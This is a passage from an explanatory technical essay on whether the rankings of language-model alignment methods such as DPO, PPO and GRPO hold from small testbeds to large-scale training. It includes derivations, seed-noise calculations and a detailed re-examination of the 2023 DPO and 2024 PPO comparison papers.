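# When alignment methods change rank between small testbeds and large-scale training

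## The methods, the small testbeds and what counts as a rank reversal

Alignment methods are training procedures that bring a language model's responses closer to what people want. Developers apply them after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. This later stage is called post-training, and dozens of methods for it now exist. Few groups can afford to compare them on a model of commercial size, so researchers use testbeds, which are small, cheap settings, each with its own model, task, reward and evaluation. They hope the ranking also holds in production-scale training, the post-training of a model meant for release, usually with tens of billions of parameters or more and a large budget.

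Small testbeds use far less compute than large-scale training. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, completed about 240 training runs on models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in roughly 235 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues (2026) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how reinforcement learning scales, according to the survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*.

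The ranking of alignment methods in small testbeds does not always carry over to large-scale training. The best-known dispute is over proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, and direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler alternative. DPO beat PPO in the paper that introduced it, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), but a better-tuned PPO beat DPO a year later in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024). To judge whether two such results amount to a rank reversal, we need to know what the methods do, what the testbeds measure, and how often chance alone would produce the same disagreement.

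### From imitation to reinforcement learning

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects example responses and trains the model to imitate them by raising the probability of each token. SFT teaches the model the form of a good answer, but it weights every example equally and does not use information about which of two responses is better.

Preference data supply that information. The SFT model writes several responses to a prompt and people rank them. In OpenAI's version of the procedure, as Wang and colleagues describe it, labelers typically rank four to nine responses at a time, and each ranking breaks down into pairs. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the response that people preferred and $y_l$ for the one they rejected. A reward model then learns to give every response a single number, $r(x,y)$, that fits these choices. The usual link between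 the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. To train the reward model, the developer minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over all pairs.

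Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model toward responses with high rewards, with a penalty for straying from its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The policy, $\pi$, is the model being trained, and the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and it measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing this divergence. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

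### How DPO follows from the same objective

PPO approaches the maximum of this objective by trial and error. DPO starts from a formula for the maximum and works backwards from it.

Take a single prompt $x$. Write the KL term as an average over responses, divide everything by $\beta$ and flip the sign, so that the maximum becomes a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right]$$

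Now define a new distribution, which takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them toward high reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the expression above gives $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

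To see the effect of $\beta$, suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of one half each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The optimal policy picks the better response 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.99% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

Knowing the formula for $\pi^*$ is not enough to compute it, because $Z(x)$ sums over every response the model could possibly write. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

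$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for human preferences that contains only the policy and the reference model. Put the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, ask which parameters make the observed preferences most likely, and the DPO loss comes out:

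$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ measures, on a log scale, how much more likely a response is under the trained model than under the reference model.

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Training doesn't require a separate reward model or sampling from the model.

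In theory, PPO with a learned reward model and DPO have the same optimum, assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the policy can represent any distribution, and training reaches the exact optimum. A real run has a finite dataset, a network that shares its parameters across all responses, and a limited number of updates. Any gap between the two methods has to come from these conditions, so it is reasonable to expect the gap to change when they change.

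### PPO, GRPO and where the responses come from

In each round of PPO, the current model writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A separate value network estimates, at each token, what score the response was on course to get. The token's advantage $A_t$ is the difference between the actual outcome and that estimate. PPO then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. To limit these changes, it tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's new probability and its probability when the model wrote it, and maximizes $\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$. Once the ratio has moved past $1 \pm \varepsilon$ in the favored direction, the token stops contributing to the gradient. PPO is complex to run because the standard set-up holds four models in memory (policy,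 reference, reward and value) and has many settings to tune.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value network. The model generates a group of responses to each prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one response in four is correct and correctness earns a reward of 1, the correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so GRPO does not distinguish good steps from bad ones within a solution. It keeps PPO's clipping but applies the KL penalty as a separate term, whereas PPO includes it in the reward. If a group's responses are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. This can happen often when a small model is trained on a hard task.

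PPO and GRPO are online methods, meaning they train on responses that the current model generates, so the training data change as the model changes. DPO in its original form is offline. It trains on a fixed dataset, which often comes from another model, so it depends on coverage, the extent to which the dataset contains the kinds of response the trained model may produce. Whether a method is online or offline is separate from whether it has a reward model. Researchers also run DPO iteratively, sampling new responses from the current model and labeling them before each round, which makes it an online method with the DPO loss. Offline training takes less compute because the model doesn't have to generate text during training. Li needed one GPU for each supervised or offline job and two for each reinforcement learning job.

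### The usual cheap testbeds

The cheapest common testbed is film-review sentiment. Rafailov and colleagues gave GPT-2-large, a small OpenAI model from 2019, the first two to eight tokens of IMDb reviews and trained it to continue them in a positive tone. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed six pairs per opening. An off-the-shelf sentiment classifier labeled all 150,000 pairs, so they didn't have to pay annotators. The classifier also provided the true reward for every trained model, which let them plot reward against KL divergence every 100 steps across 22 training runs. No other testbed shows as clearly how well a method optimizes its objective. But the task rewards only positive sentiment, and the classifier, unlike people, always gives the same text the same score, so the testbed would not reveal whether a method handles noisy or contradictory labels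 badly.

Reddit summarization is closer to real use. The model reads a forum post and writes a short summary. The training pairs come with human judgments that Stiennon and colleagues collected for earlier research, so researchers avoid the expense of collecting their own, and the outputs are short enough to judge quickly. The task leaves out most of what an assistant does, such as conversation, long reasoning, code, or deciding when to refuse. Evaluation also usually relies on a substitute for human judgment. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model of 6 billion parameters on this task and used GPT-4 to choose between each summary and a human-written one. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the team switched to a prompt that also mentioned concision. The rank of a method that tends to produce long outputs could therefore depend on how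 that prompt is worded.

Many comparisons use a set of 170,000 helpful-and-harmless dialogues released by the AI company Anthropic. Each dialogue ends with two responses from a large model and a label for the one a person preferred. The requests are varied, and the labels are again free but noisy. Wang and colleagues report that Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict so strongly that a reward model trained on one alone does worse than chance on the other, and a method's score can depend on the mixture. Outside researchers don't have the model that wrote the responses, so for their runs on this dataset, Rafailov and colleagues had to build a substitute reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

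In grade-school mathematics, a short program rather than a judge scores the answers. The standard dataset, GSM8K, has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, and the score is the share of final answers that match exactly. The check takes very little compute and is repeatable, and flattering wording is unlikely to raise the score. It doesn't measure anything that depends on taste or values, which is a limitation in a testbed for alignment methods. Exact matching also marks correct answers wrong if they are in the wrong format, so the score partly measures formatting.

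Some researchers instead train a large reward model on human preferences and treat its scores as the ground truth. This "gold" model labels the training pairs, the competing methods learn from those labels (PPO by first training a smaller reward model on them), and the gold model scores the results. As in the sentiment set-up, labels are unlimited, but the gold model judges more than sentiment. Researchers can also watch for over-optimization, in which the smaller reward model's score keeps climbing while the gold score falls. Anthropic ran a related check by splitting its preference data in half, training a reward model on each half, and optimizing against only one of the models. The two scores agreed early on but diverged at high reward. A gold model's mistakes count as correct answers, so a method that exploits them will look good.

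### What counts as a reversal

Let $s(A, c)$ be the average score of method $A$ over infinitely many runs in setting $c$, where the setting includes the model, the data, the tuning effort, the length of training and the evaluation. Let $\Delta(c) = s(A,c) - s(B,c)$ be the difference between methods $A$ and $B$. A rank reversal occurs when $\Delta$ is positive in one setting and negative in another. A lead that shrinks from 9 points to 1 is not a reversal, though it may matter more to someone choosing a method than a change from +0.5 to −0.5.

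For longer lists of methods, researchers often report a rank correlation (Spearman's rho), which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. Both high and low values can mislead. For example, swapping the top two of five methods leaves rho at 0.9, even though the developer would now pick a different method.

The evaluation counts as part of the setting because changing it alone can reverse the result of a comparison. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a self-published account of training on one or a few GPUs, describes a 14-billion-parameter model that beat its untrained version by 16.7 points when it answered directly but lost to it by 23.6 points when both could reason at length first. In another comparison, one method led on validation accuracy at step 40 but never finished its run, and a different method reached the highest training reward within 100 steps. Both cases are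 reversals by the definition above, but they involve a change in measurement and shouldn't be attributed to model size.

In a within-study reversal, one team compares both methods in both settings, using the same code, data and evaluation and keeping other differences as small as it can. Anthropic's early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback is an example, if training and not training count as the two methods. The training lowered the scores of small models on standard language benchmarks and raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. Model size is the likely cause, because the team varied it deliberately.

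A disagreement between two studies is weaker evidence. Li points out that each paper on a new algorithm tends to use its own base model, dataset and evaluation suite. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tabulates how the developers of 21 open reasoning models tested them on the same competition mathematics exam. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, ranged from 0 to 0.7, and the number of answers averaged per question ranged from 1 to 64. When two such studies rank different methods first, at least one of these differences may be responsible, but the results don't show which. The conflicting 2023 and 2024 results on DPO and PPO are a disagreement of this kind.

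### How often chance produces a reversal

The final score of a training run depends partly on its random seed, which sets things like the order of the data and the sampling of responses. Suppose method A is truly 1 point better than method B, single runs scatter around each method's average with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a study trains three seeds per method. The average of three runs then has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{3} \approx 1.15$ points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 1.15 \approx 1.63$ points. The observed gap follows a bell curve centered at 1 with a standard deviation of 1.63, so A scores higher in about 73% of such studies.

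Now let a second team repeat the study exactly. The two teams disagree when one is right and the other wrong, which happens with probability $2 \times 0.73 \times 0.27 \approx 0.39$. Two competent groups running the identical experiment would announce opposite winners 39% of the time, with no real reversal anywhere. The same arithmetic for other cases, always with a true gap of 1 point:

| Seed standard deviation | Seeds per method | One study picks the better method | Two studies disagree |
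|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 3 | 99% | 1% |
| 2 points | 1 | 64% | 46% |
| 2 points | 3 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 points | 10 | 87% | 23% |
| 2 points | 22 | 95% | 9% |
| 5 points | 3 | 60% | 48% |

Real testbeds cover this whole range. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant over three seeds and reports standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.6 points, against a gap of about 2.2 points between the methods. Its scores average 32 attempts per problem over six mathematics benchmarks, which probably explains much of the low variation. Li's standard deviations on grade-school mathematics run from about 0.2 to 2.0 points, depending on the method and the model size. Large models can still vary widely between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to reason in Greek, whose accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three seeds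 of one configuration. That spread was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the study, and measuring it overturned five conclusions in the draft.

Within the same runs, the ranking of two methods can change with the seed on one metric and stay the same on another. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant, using each to train a 7-billion-parameter model with three seeds. GRPO solved a larger share of competition problems at the first attempt with two of the seeds, by 0.1 and 0.5 points, but a smaller share with the third, by 1.0 point. The variant solved a larger share at least once in 256 attempts with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points.

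Evaluation also adds noise, even when the trained model stays fixed. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the seed for sampling answers, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. The largest deviations were on two exams with 30 and 40 questions, where each question is worth 3.3 and 2.5 points respectively. GSM8K, with 1,319 test problems, is much less noisy, but a score near 50% still has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

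A reported deviation of zero across seeds can be a sign of a software fault. Li later discovered that his software had passed seeds to the data loader incorrectly, making supposedly different runs identical. When he fixed the fault and repeated part of the work, the results varied between seeds. He suspects that other studies have the same problem.

A measured sign change should count as a reversal only if the gap between the methods is larger than the noise in each setting. With three seeds per method and a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap must be about 4.5 points in each direction to pass an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. Many published differences between alignment methods are smaller than that.

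## DPO beat PPO in 2023, and a better-tuned PPO beat DPO in 2024

The 2023 and 2024 papers on DPO and PPO reach opposite conclusions, but from different tasks. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues compared the two methods on film-review sentiment and Reddit summarization, while in 2024 Xu and colleagues used assistant dialogue, safety and competitive programming. No task has results for both methods in both papers, so comparing the papers alone can't show that the ranking reversed. The best evidence of a reversal is in the 2024 paper, where Xu and colleagues changed only PPO's settings and PPO went from far behind DPO to well ahead.

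### What the 2023 paper tested

On the sentiment task, Rafailov and colleagues measured how much reward each method earned at a given KL divergence from the reference model. Comparing final rewards alone would have favored whichever method drifted furthest. They ran PPO with target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12, and DPO with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence.

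DPO still came out ahead when the team trained PPO directly on the sentiment classifier's scores, which are the true reward in this testbed, so a poor reward model can't explain the result. The team also worked on PPO's settings. One version used the defaults of TRL, a popular open-source training library, and a second normalized the rewards, used 1,024 responses per step and had further tuning.

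The comparison with the true reward shows that PPO fell short of what it could have achieved. For a given $\beta$, the exact solution of the training objective earns the most reward that any policy can earn at that KL divergence. If DPO earned more than PPO at the same divergence, PPO had not reached that solution. Fully optimizing the true reward would have let PPO at least match DPO, but the experiment doesn't measure how much tuning or compute that would have taken. A method that gets close to the optimum with little of either has a real advantage.

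For summarization, both methods started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model. With each method at its best sampling temperature, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57% of the time. If each win rate came from 300 comparisons, the difference would have a standard error of about 4 points, so a gap of this size is weak evidence that DPO was better. PPO was also more sensitive to temperature, and at high temperatures its win rate fell to that of the base GPT-J. The team said they had not meaningfully tuned $\beta$ for DPO on this task.

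When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summary to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgments. GPT-4's ranking depended on the prompt. It preferred DPO 54% of the time when asked to consider concision, but only 47% of the time with a simpler prompt. DPO also did better on news articles, a kind of text that neither model had seen in this training. Its summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's.

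The 2023 paper has no proper PPO result for dialogue. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. They also tried an existing PPO model from another source, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model. Instead, they compared DPO with best-of-128, in which a fine-tuned model writes 128 responses and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. DPO matched or beat best-of-128. They considered best-of-128 a rough proxy for PPO because both optimize the same reward, but it involves no reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show how well a working PPO run would have done.

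### Tuning PPO on programming problems

ChatGPT and Claude were trained with reinforcement learning using a reward model, while DPO models were doing best on academic benchmarks. (Meta later chose DPO for Llama 3.) This mismatch led Xu and colleagues to suspect that academic PPO runs had poor settings. They tested this by adding three techniques to a basic PPO implementation, one after another.

The clearest results come from APPS, a collection of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. A program that passes all of a problem's tests earns a reward of 10, and any other program earns 0. The score, pass@5, is the share of problems that the model solves with at least one of five programs. All the models in this table are versions of CodeLlama-34B, a coding model with 34 billion parameters:

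| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalization | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + large batch | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Advantage normalization subtracts the average advantage in a batch from each advantage and divides the result by the standard deviation. Without it, the scale of the updates depends on the scale of the reward and on how many programs in the batch passed. Adding normalization raised the introductory score by 20.1 points.

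Larger batches probably help because correct programs are rare. A model with a pass@5 of 3.9% solves a competition problem on a single attempt between 0.8% and 3.9% of the time, depending on how evenly its successes are spread over the problems. If the rate is similar in training, 64 attempts would contain about 0.5 to 2.5 correct programs, and 512 would contain about 4 to 20. With so few successes in a small batch, chance strongly affects each update.

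The third technique replaces the frozen reference model with a slowly moving average of the policy. This relaxes the KL penalty, since the policy no longer has to stay close to the original SFT model. It also changes the training objective, so the last 2.1 points on introductory problems do not come purely from better optimization.

PPO's rank depends on these settings. The basic version scored 16.2 points below iterative DPO on introductory problems, and the full version scored 10.2 points above it. Xu and colleagues don't report the variation across seeds, but if single runs had a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two runs would have a standard error of 2.8 points, and both gaps are much larger than that. The reversal is real, and PPO's configuration caused it, because the model, problems and evaluation stayed the same. The gain from each technique is less certain,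 because the team added them in only one order.

These PPO settings made much less difference on dialogue. On Anthropic's data, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the SFT model scored 0.532 on a reward model used only for evaluation, DPO scored 0.611, basic PPO 0.706, and the full version of PPO 0.718. A researcher who tuned PPO on this task could reasonably have concluded that batch size and advantage normalization hardly matter. Even basic PPO beat DPO here, so poor PPO settings can reverse the ranking on programming problems without doing so on dialogue.

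On CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems, basic PPO solved 4.3% of the problems when given ten attempts at each, compared with 0.9% for the SFT model. With a thousand attempts, basic PPO solved 7.7% and the SFT model 12.0%. Training had made the model more likely to succeed within a few attempts but had narrowed the range of problems it could solve. The full version of PPO beat the SFT model in both cases, solving 6.8% with ten attempts and 21.4% with a thousand.

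### Larger models gained more from PPO

Xu and colleagues repeated the APPS comparison with CodeLlama models of three sizes. These are the scores on introductory problems:

| Model size | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO | PPO minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% | −0.6 |
| 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% | +2.7 |
| 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% | +5.8 |

PPO beat iterative DPO at every size, but its rank relative to SFT changed with scale. The SFT model led PPO by 0.2 to 0.6 points at all three difficulty levels at 7B, while PPO led at all three at 34B and more than doubled the score on competition problems.

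The 7B difference is too small to show that SFT is better. It is safer to conclude that PPO made no measurable difference at 7B and a large one at 34B. A developer who tests PPO on the 7B model might still see no benefit from a method that takes much more compute, and wrongly leave it out of the large run.

One plausible cause is that reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reinforce, and the larger model finds more of them. With only a few examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the 34B model solved 32.8% of introductory problems and the 7B model solved 10.8%. Another is that the PPO settings may suit the 34B model best, because the team used that model for its step-by-step tuning on code and lists a single set of settings for all sizes. Separating the two explanations would require tuning PPO again at 7B.

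The iterative DPO results are a reason for caution about any trend with model size. Iterative DPO scored 9.1 points below SFT at 7B, 0.7 below at 13B and 4.4 below at 34B. A smooth effect of size would not normally reverse direction like this, so either the runs were noisy or DPO was unstable. PPO's steady improvement comes from the same small number of runs.

### Dialogue and safety

PPO's lead on dialogue depends partly on how the responses are evaluated. On the evaluation reward model, DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. When GPT-4 compared PPO with DPO on 100 prompts, PPO won 42, DPO won 30 and 28 were ties. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 20% of the time. Human judges preferred PPO in 45% of comparisons and DPO in 29%, and called the rest ties, but GPT-4 agreed with them only 60% of the time.

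The reward scores may exaggerate the differences. Iterative DPO scored much higher than DPO, but GPT-4 preferred each method's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 55% of the time. Unlike ordinary DPO, PPO and iterative DPO learn from a reward model, so an evaluation by another reward model could favor them if the two reward models have similar biases.

SafeRLHF tests a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Each entry has two responses, with labels for which one is more helpful, which one is safer, and whether each is safe. Xu and colleagues combined these labels into a single preference, choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. The next table has the results for Llama 2 7B with different starting models and datasets. Helpfulness is relative to a model that the dataset's creators released, and the safety rate is the share of safe responses.

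| Condition | DPO helpfulness | DPO safety | PPO helpfulness | PPO safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General SFT model | −4.19 | 55.4% | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| Extra SFT on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% | 4.47 | 99.6% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% | 5.88 | 92.6% |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% | −8.04 | 94.9% |

DPO's safety rate ranged from 55% to 96%, while PPO's stayed above 92%, which supports the view that DPO depends more on its starting model and data. But the last row contradicts the abstract's claim that PPO surpasses the other methods in all cases. With both kinds of pair removed, DPO was far more helpful than PPO, slightly safer, and better on a separate measure of harm.

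Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's poor result there to the reward model, which learned only about safety because every remaining pair contained one safe and one unsafe response. Refusing to answer is always safe, so PPO learned to refuse. DPO may have benefited somewhat from its starting model, since its runs on the filtered data began from the model with extra SFT, while PPO's apparently began from the general one. Even so, the change of data took PPO from being more helpful than DPO to being much less helpful.

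The paper's main SafeRLHF comparison doesn't hold the data fixed either. For Llama 2, it compares the DPO result in the last row with the PPO result in the first row. The last row has DPO's best safety rate but also one of its lower helpfulness scores.

Iterative DPO closed the safety gap with PPO but remained less helpful. Its safety rate reached 86.7% after one round and 99.9% after three, while its helpfulness score stayed close to −3. With the older Llama 1 model, iterative DPO was safer than PPO, at 100.0% against 98.6%, and again less helpful.

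### The three-action counterexample

Xu and colleagues also argue that DPO has a basic theoretical weakness. Suppose a model can give only three responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The dataset contains a single comparison, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$. If the trained policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is

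$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when $b = 0$, for any positive $a$. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 therefore minimizes the loss, although 90% of its responses are ones that nobody evaluated. PPO cannot produce this policy. Its optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability. The paper gives a general proof that every PPO solution also minimizes the DPO loss, and uses this example only to show that DPO also has solutions that PPO excludes.

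The example depends on the reference model giving $y_3$ zero probability. Rafailov and colleagues prove their equivalence result only for reference models that give every response a positive probability, and a language model's output layer does give every token a positive probability. In the example, the reward that DPO implicitly assigns to $y_3$ is $\beta \log(0.9/0)$, which is infinite, so DPO's derivation doesn't apply.

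Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 instead. The DPO loss formula is the same, so the policy that favors $y_3$ still has a perfect loss. PPO can now reach that policy too, since the single comparison doesn't constrain the reward model's score for $y_3$. If the reward model scores $y_3$ higher than $y_1$ by 0.61, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal PPO policy gives $y_3$ nine times the probability of $y_1$, which is the same 0.9 to 0.1 split. If the reward model scores them equally, PPO leaves $y_3$ at about 2%. The claim that DPO allows more solutions than PPO therefore doesn't hold when every response has a positive reference probability, because the two methods then allow the same ones.

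The training path also matters. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable number (a logit) for each response and converts these numbers to probabilities with a softmax. Then $\log(a/b)$ is the difference between the first two logits, and the DPO loss doesn't involve the third. Starting from the reference model, training raises the first logit, lowers the second by the same amount and leaves the third unchanged. Because $y_1$ and $y_2$ start out equally likely, the probability of $y_3$ shrinks toward zero, so standard gradient descent would not find the bad solution in this example. If $y_2$ started out more likely than $y_1$, some of the probability it lost would go to $y_3$ for a while.

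Real networks share parameters across responses, so raising the probability of one response can also raise the probability of others that nobody compared. Xu and colleagues showed this with small neural networks in a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of responses outside the dataset, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model overvalued some of these responses too, but PPO kept their probabilities low. The toy problem is better evidence than the counterexample because it doesn't rely on a probability being zero.

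PPO has a practical advantage because it samples from the policy during training. If the probability of $y_3$ starts to rise, PPO will generate $y_3$, score it and apply the KL penalty to it. Offline DPO never generates $y_3$, so it has no direct check on that probability. Sampling protects PPO only if the reward model gives sensible scores to unfamiliar responses, and the filtered SafeRLHF data show what can happen when it doesn't. Later theoretical work expresses the same concern in terms of coverage.

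The team's experiments with real models fit this account. On APPS, the team trained a 13B model with each method, once from the pretrained model and once from an SFT model closer to the preference data. Starting from the SFT model raised DPO's average pass@5 from 0.24% to 12.8% and PPO's from 13.8% to 15.1%. When the team reduced the dialogue data to a subset about helpfulness, PPO's reward fell from 0.718 to 0.602 and DPO's fell from 0.615 to 0.544, barely above the SFT model's 0.532.

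### Whether DPO had equal tuning

The most extreme result is on CodeContests. Xu and colleagues sampled 1,000 programs per problem from each 34B model, ran them on the public tests and submitted ten for the hidden tests. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems, PPO 22.4%, iterative DPO 3.2% and DPO 0.0%. PPO also beat the previous best result, 16.4% by the 41B-parameter AlphaCode.

A score of 0.0% means that training destroyed an ability the model already had. The DPO model produced many meaningless pieces of code after a single pass through the data. Its training pairs consisted of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset rather than programs the model had written itself. That is a hard case for offline training, but the collapse could also reflect bad settings. The team gave the two methods different amounts of attention:

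| Setting | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00001 (policy), 0.000005 (value network) |
| Batch size | Several tried, best reported | 512 by default, after tests of several sizes |
| $\beta$ | 0.1; also tried 0.05 and 0.2 | 0.1; also tried 0, 0.05 and 0.2 |
| Passes over dialogue data | 2 | 5 |
| Passes over programming data | 1 | 16 |
| Changes to the algorithm | Iterative version | Three techniques, tested step by step |

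The team trained DPO for less time because even one pass over the programming data made the model worse. Longer training with the same settings would probably not have helped. But the team reports no search over DPO's learning rate, and a lower rate is an obvious thing to try when a model collapses in one pass. The team tried different values of $\beta$ on dialogue with a 7B model and on APPS with a 13B model, but doesn't report doing so on CodeContests.

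On the tasks where the team did vary $\beta$, changing it made little difference to DPO. DPO averaged 12.6%, 12.0% and 12.3% on APPS for the three values, while PPO averaged 14.1% to 15.1% at the same values, so a poor choice of $\beta$ doesn't explain DPO's deficit there. The small differences between DPO's scores may not mean much, because the paper reports 12.8% in one table and 12.0% in another for what appears to be the same DPO setup.

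Xu and colleagues say they kept the checkpoint with the best validation score for PPO, but don't say they did so for DPO. The same rule would have limited DPO's losses, because the SFT model that training starts from is itself a possible checkpoint. Choosing that checkpoint would have given DPO about 15% on CodeContests instead of zero and reduced PPO's lead from 22.4 points to about 7. On APPS, replacing iterative DPO's scores with the SFT model's eliminates PPO's lead on introductory problems at 7B and leaves a lead of 2.7 points at 13B and 5.8 points at 34B.

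PPO still wins on the two larger models after this adjustment, and DPO never improves on the SFT model. The 2024 results therefore support PPO for programming problems, where a program can check the answers, when the model has at least 13B parameters. The zero on CodeContests is poor evidence of how large PPO's advantage is. The experiments also don't rule out that better-tuned DPO runs would have beaten the SFT model.

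### How much PPO depends on its implementation

According to the undertuned-baseline explanation, DPO won in 2023 because it was compared with a poorly tuned PPO. The APPS experiment shows that PPO's settings can make that much difference. But Xu and colleagues did not rerun the 2023 tasks, and the tuned PPO in the sentiment experiment already had large batches and normalized rewards. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence for summarization in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They rebuilt OpenAI's original summarization pipeline with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds at each size.

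The team identified more than 20 implementation details. Many would not appear in a mathematical description of PPO, and some can break a run without an error message. One is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Huang and colleagues turned it off. Before any update, the probability ratio that PPO clips should be exactly 1 for every token, but with dropout on, the two probabilities in the ratio come from different random parts of the network. If that alone raises a token's log-probability by 0.2, the ratio becomes 1.22, which is outside PPO's usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

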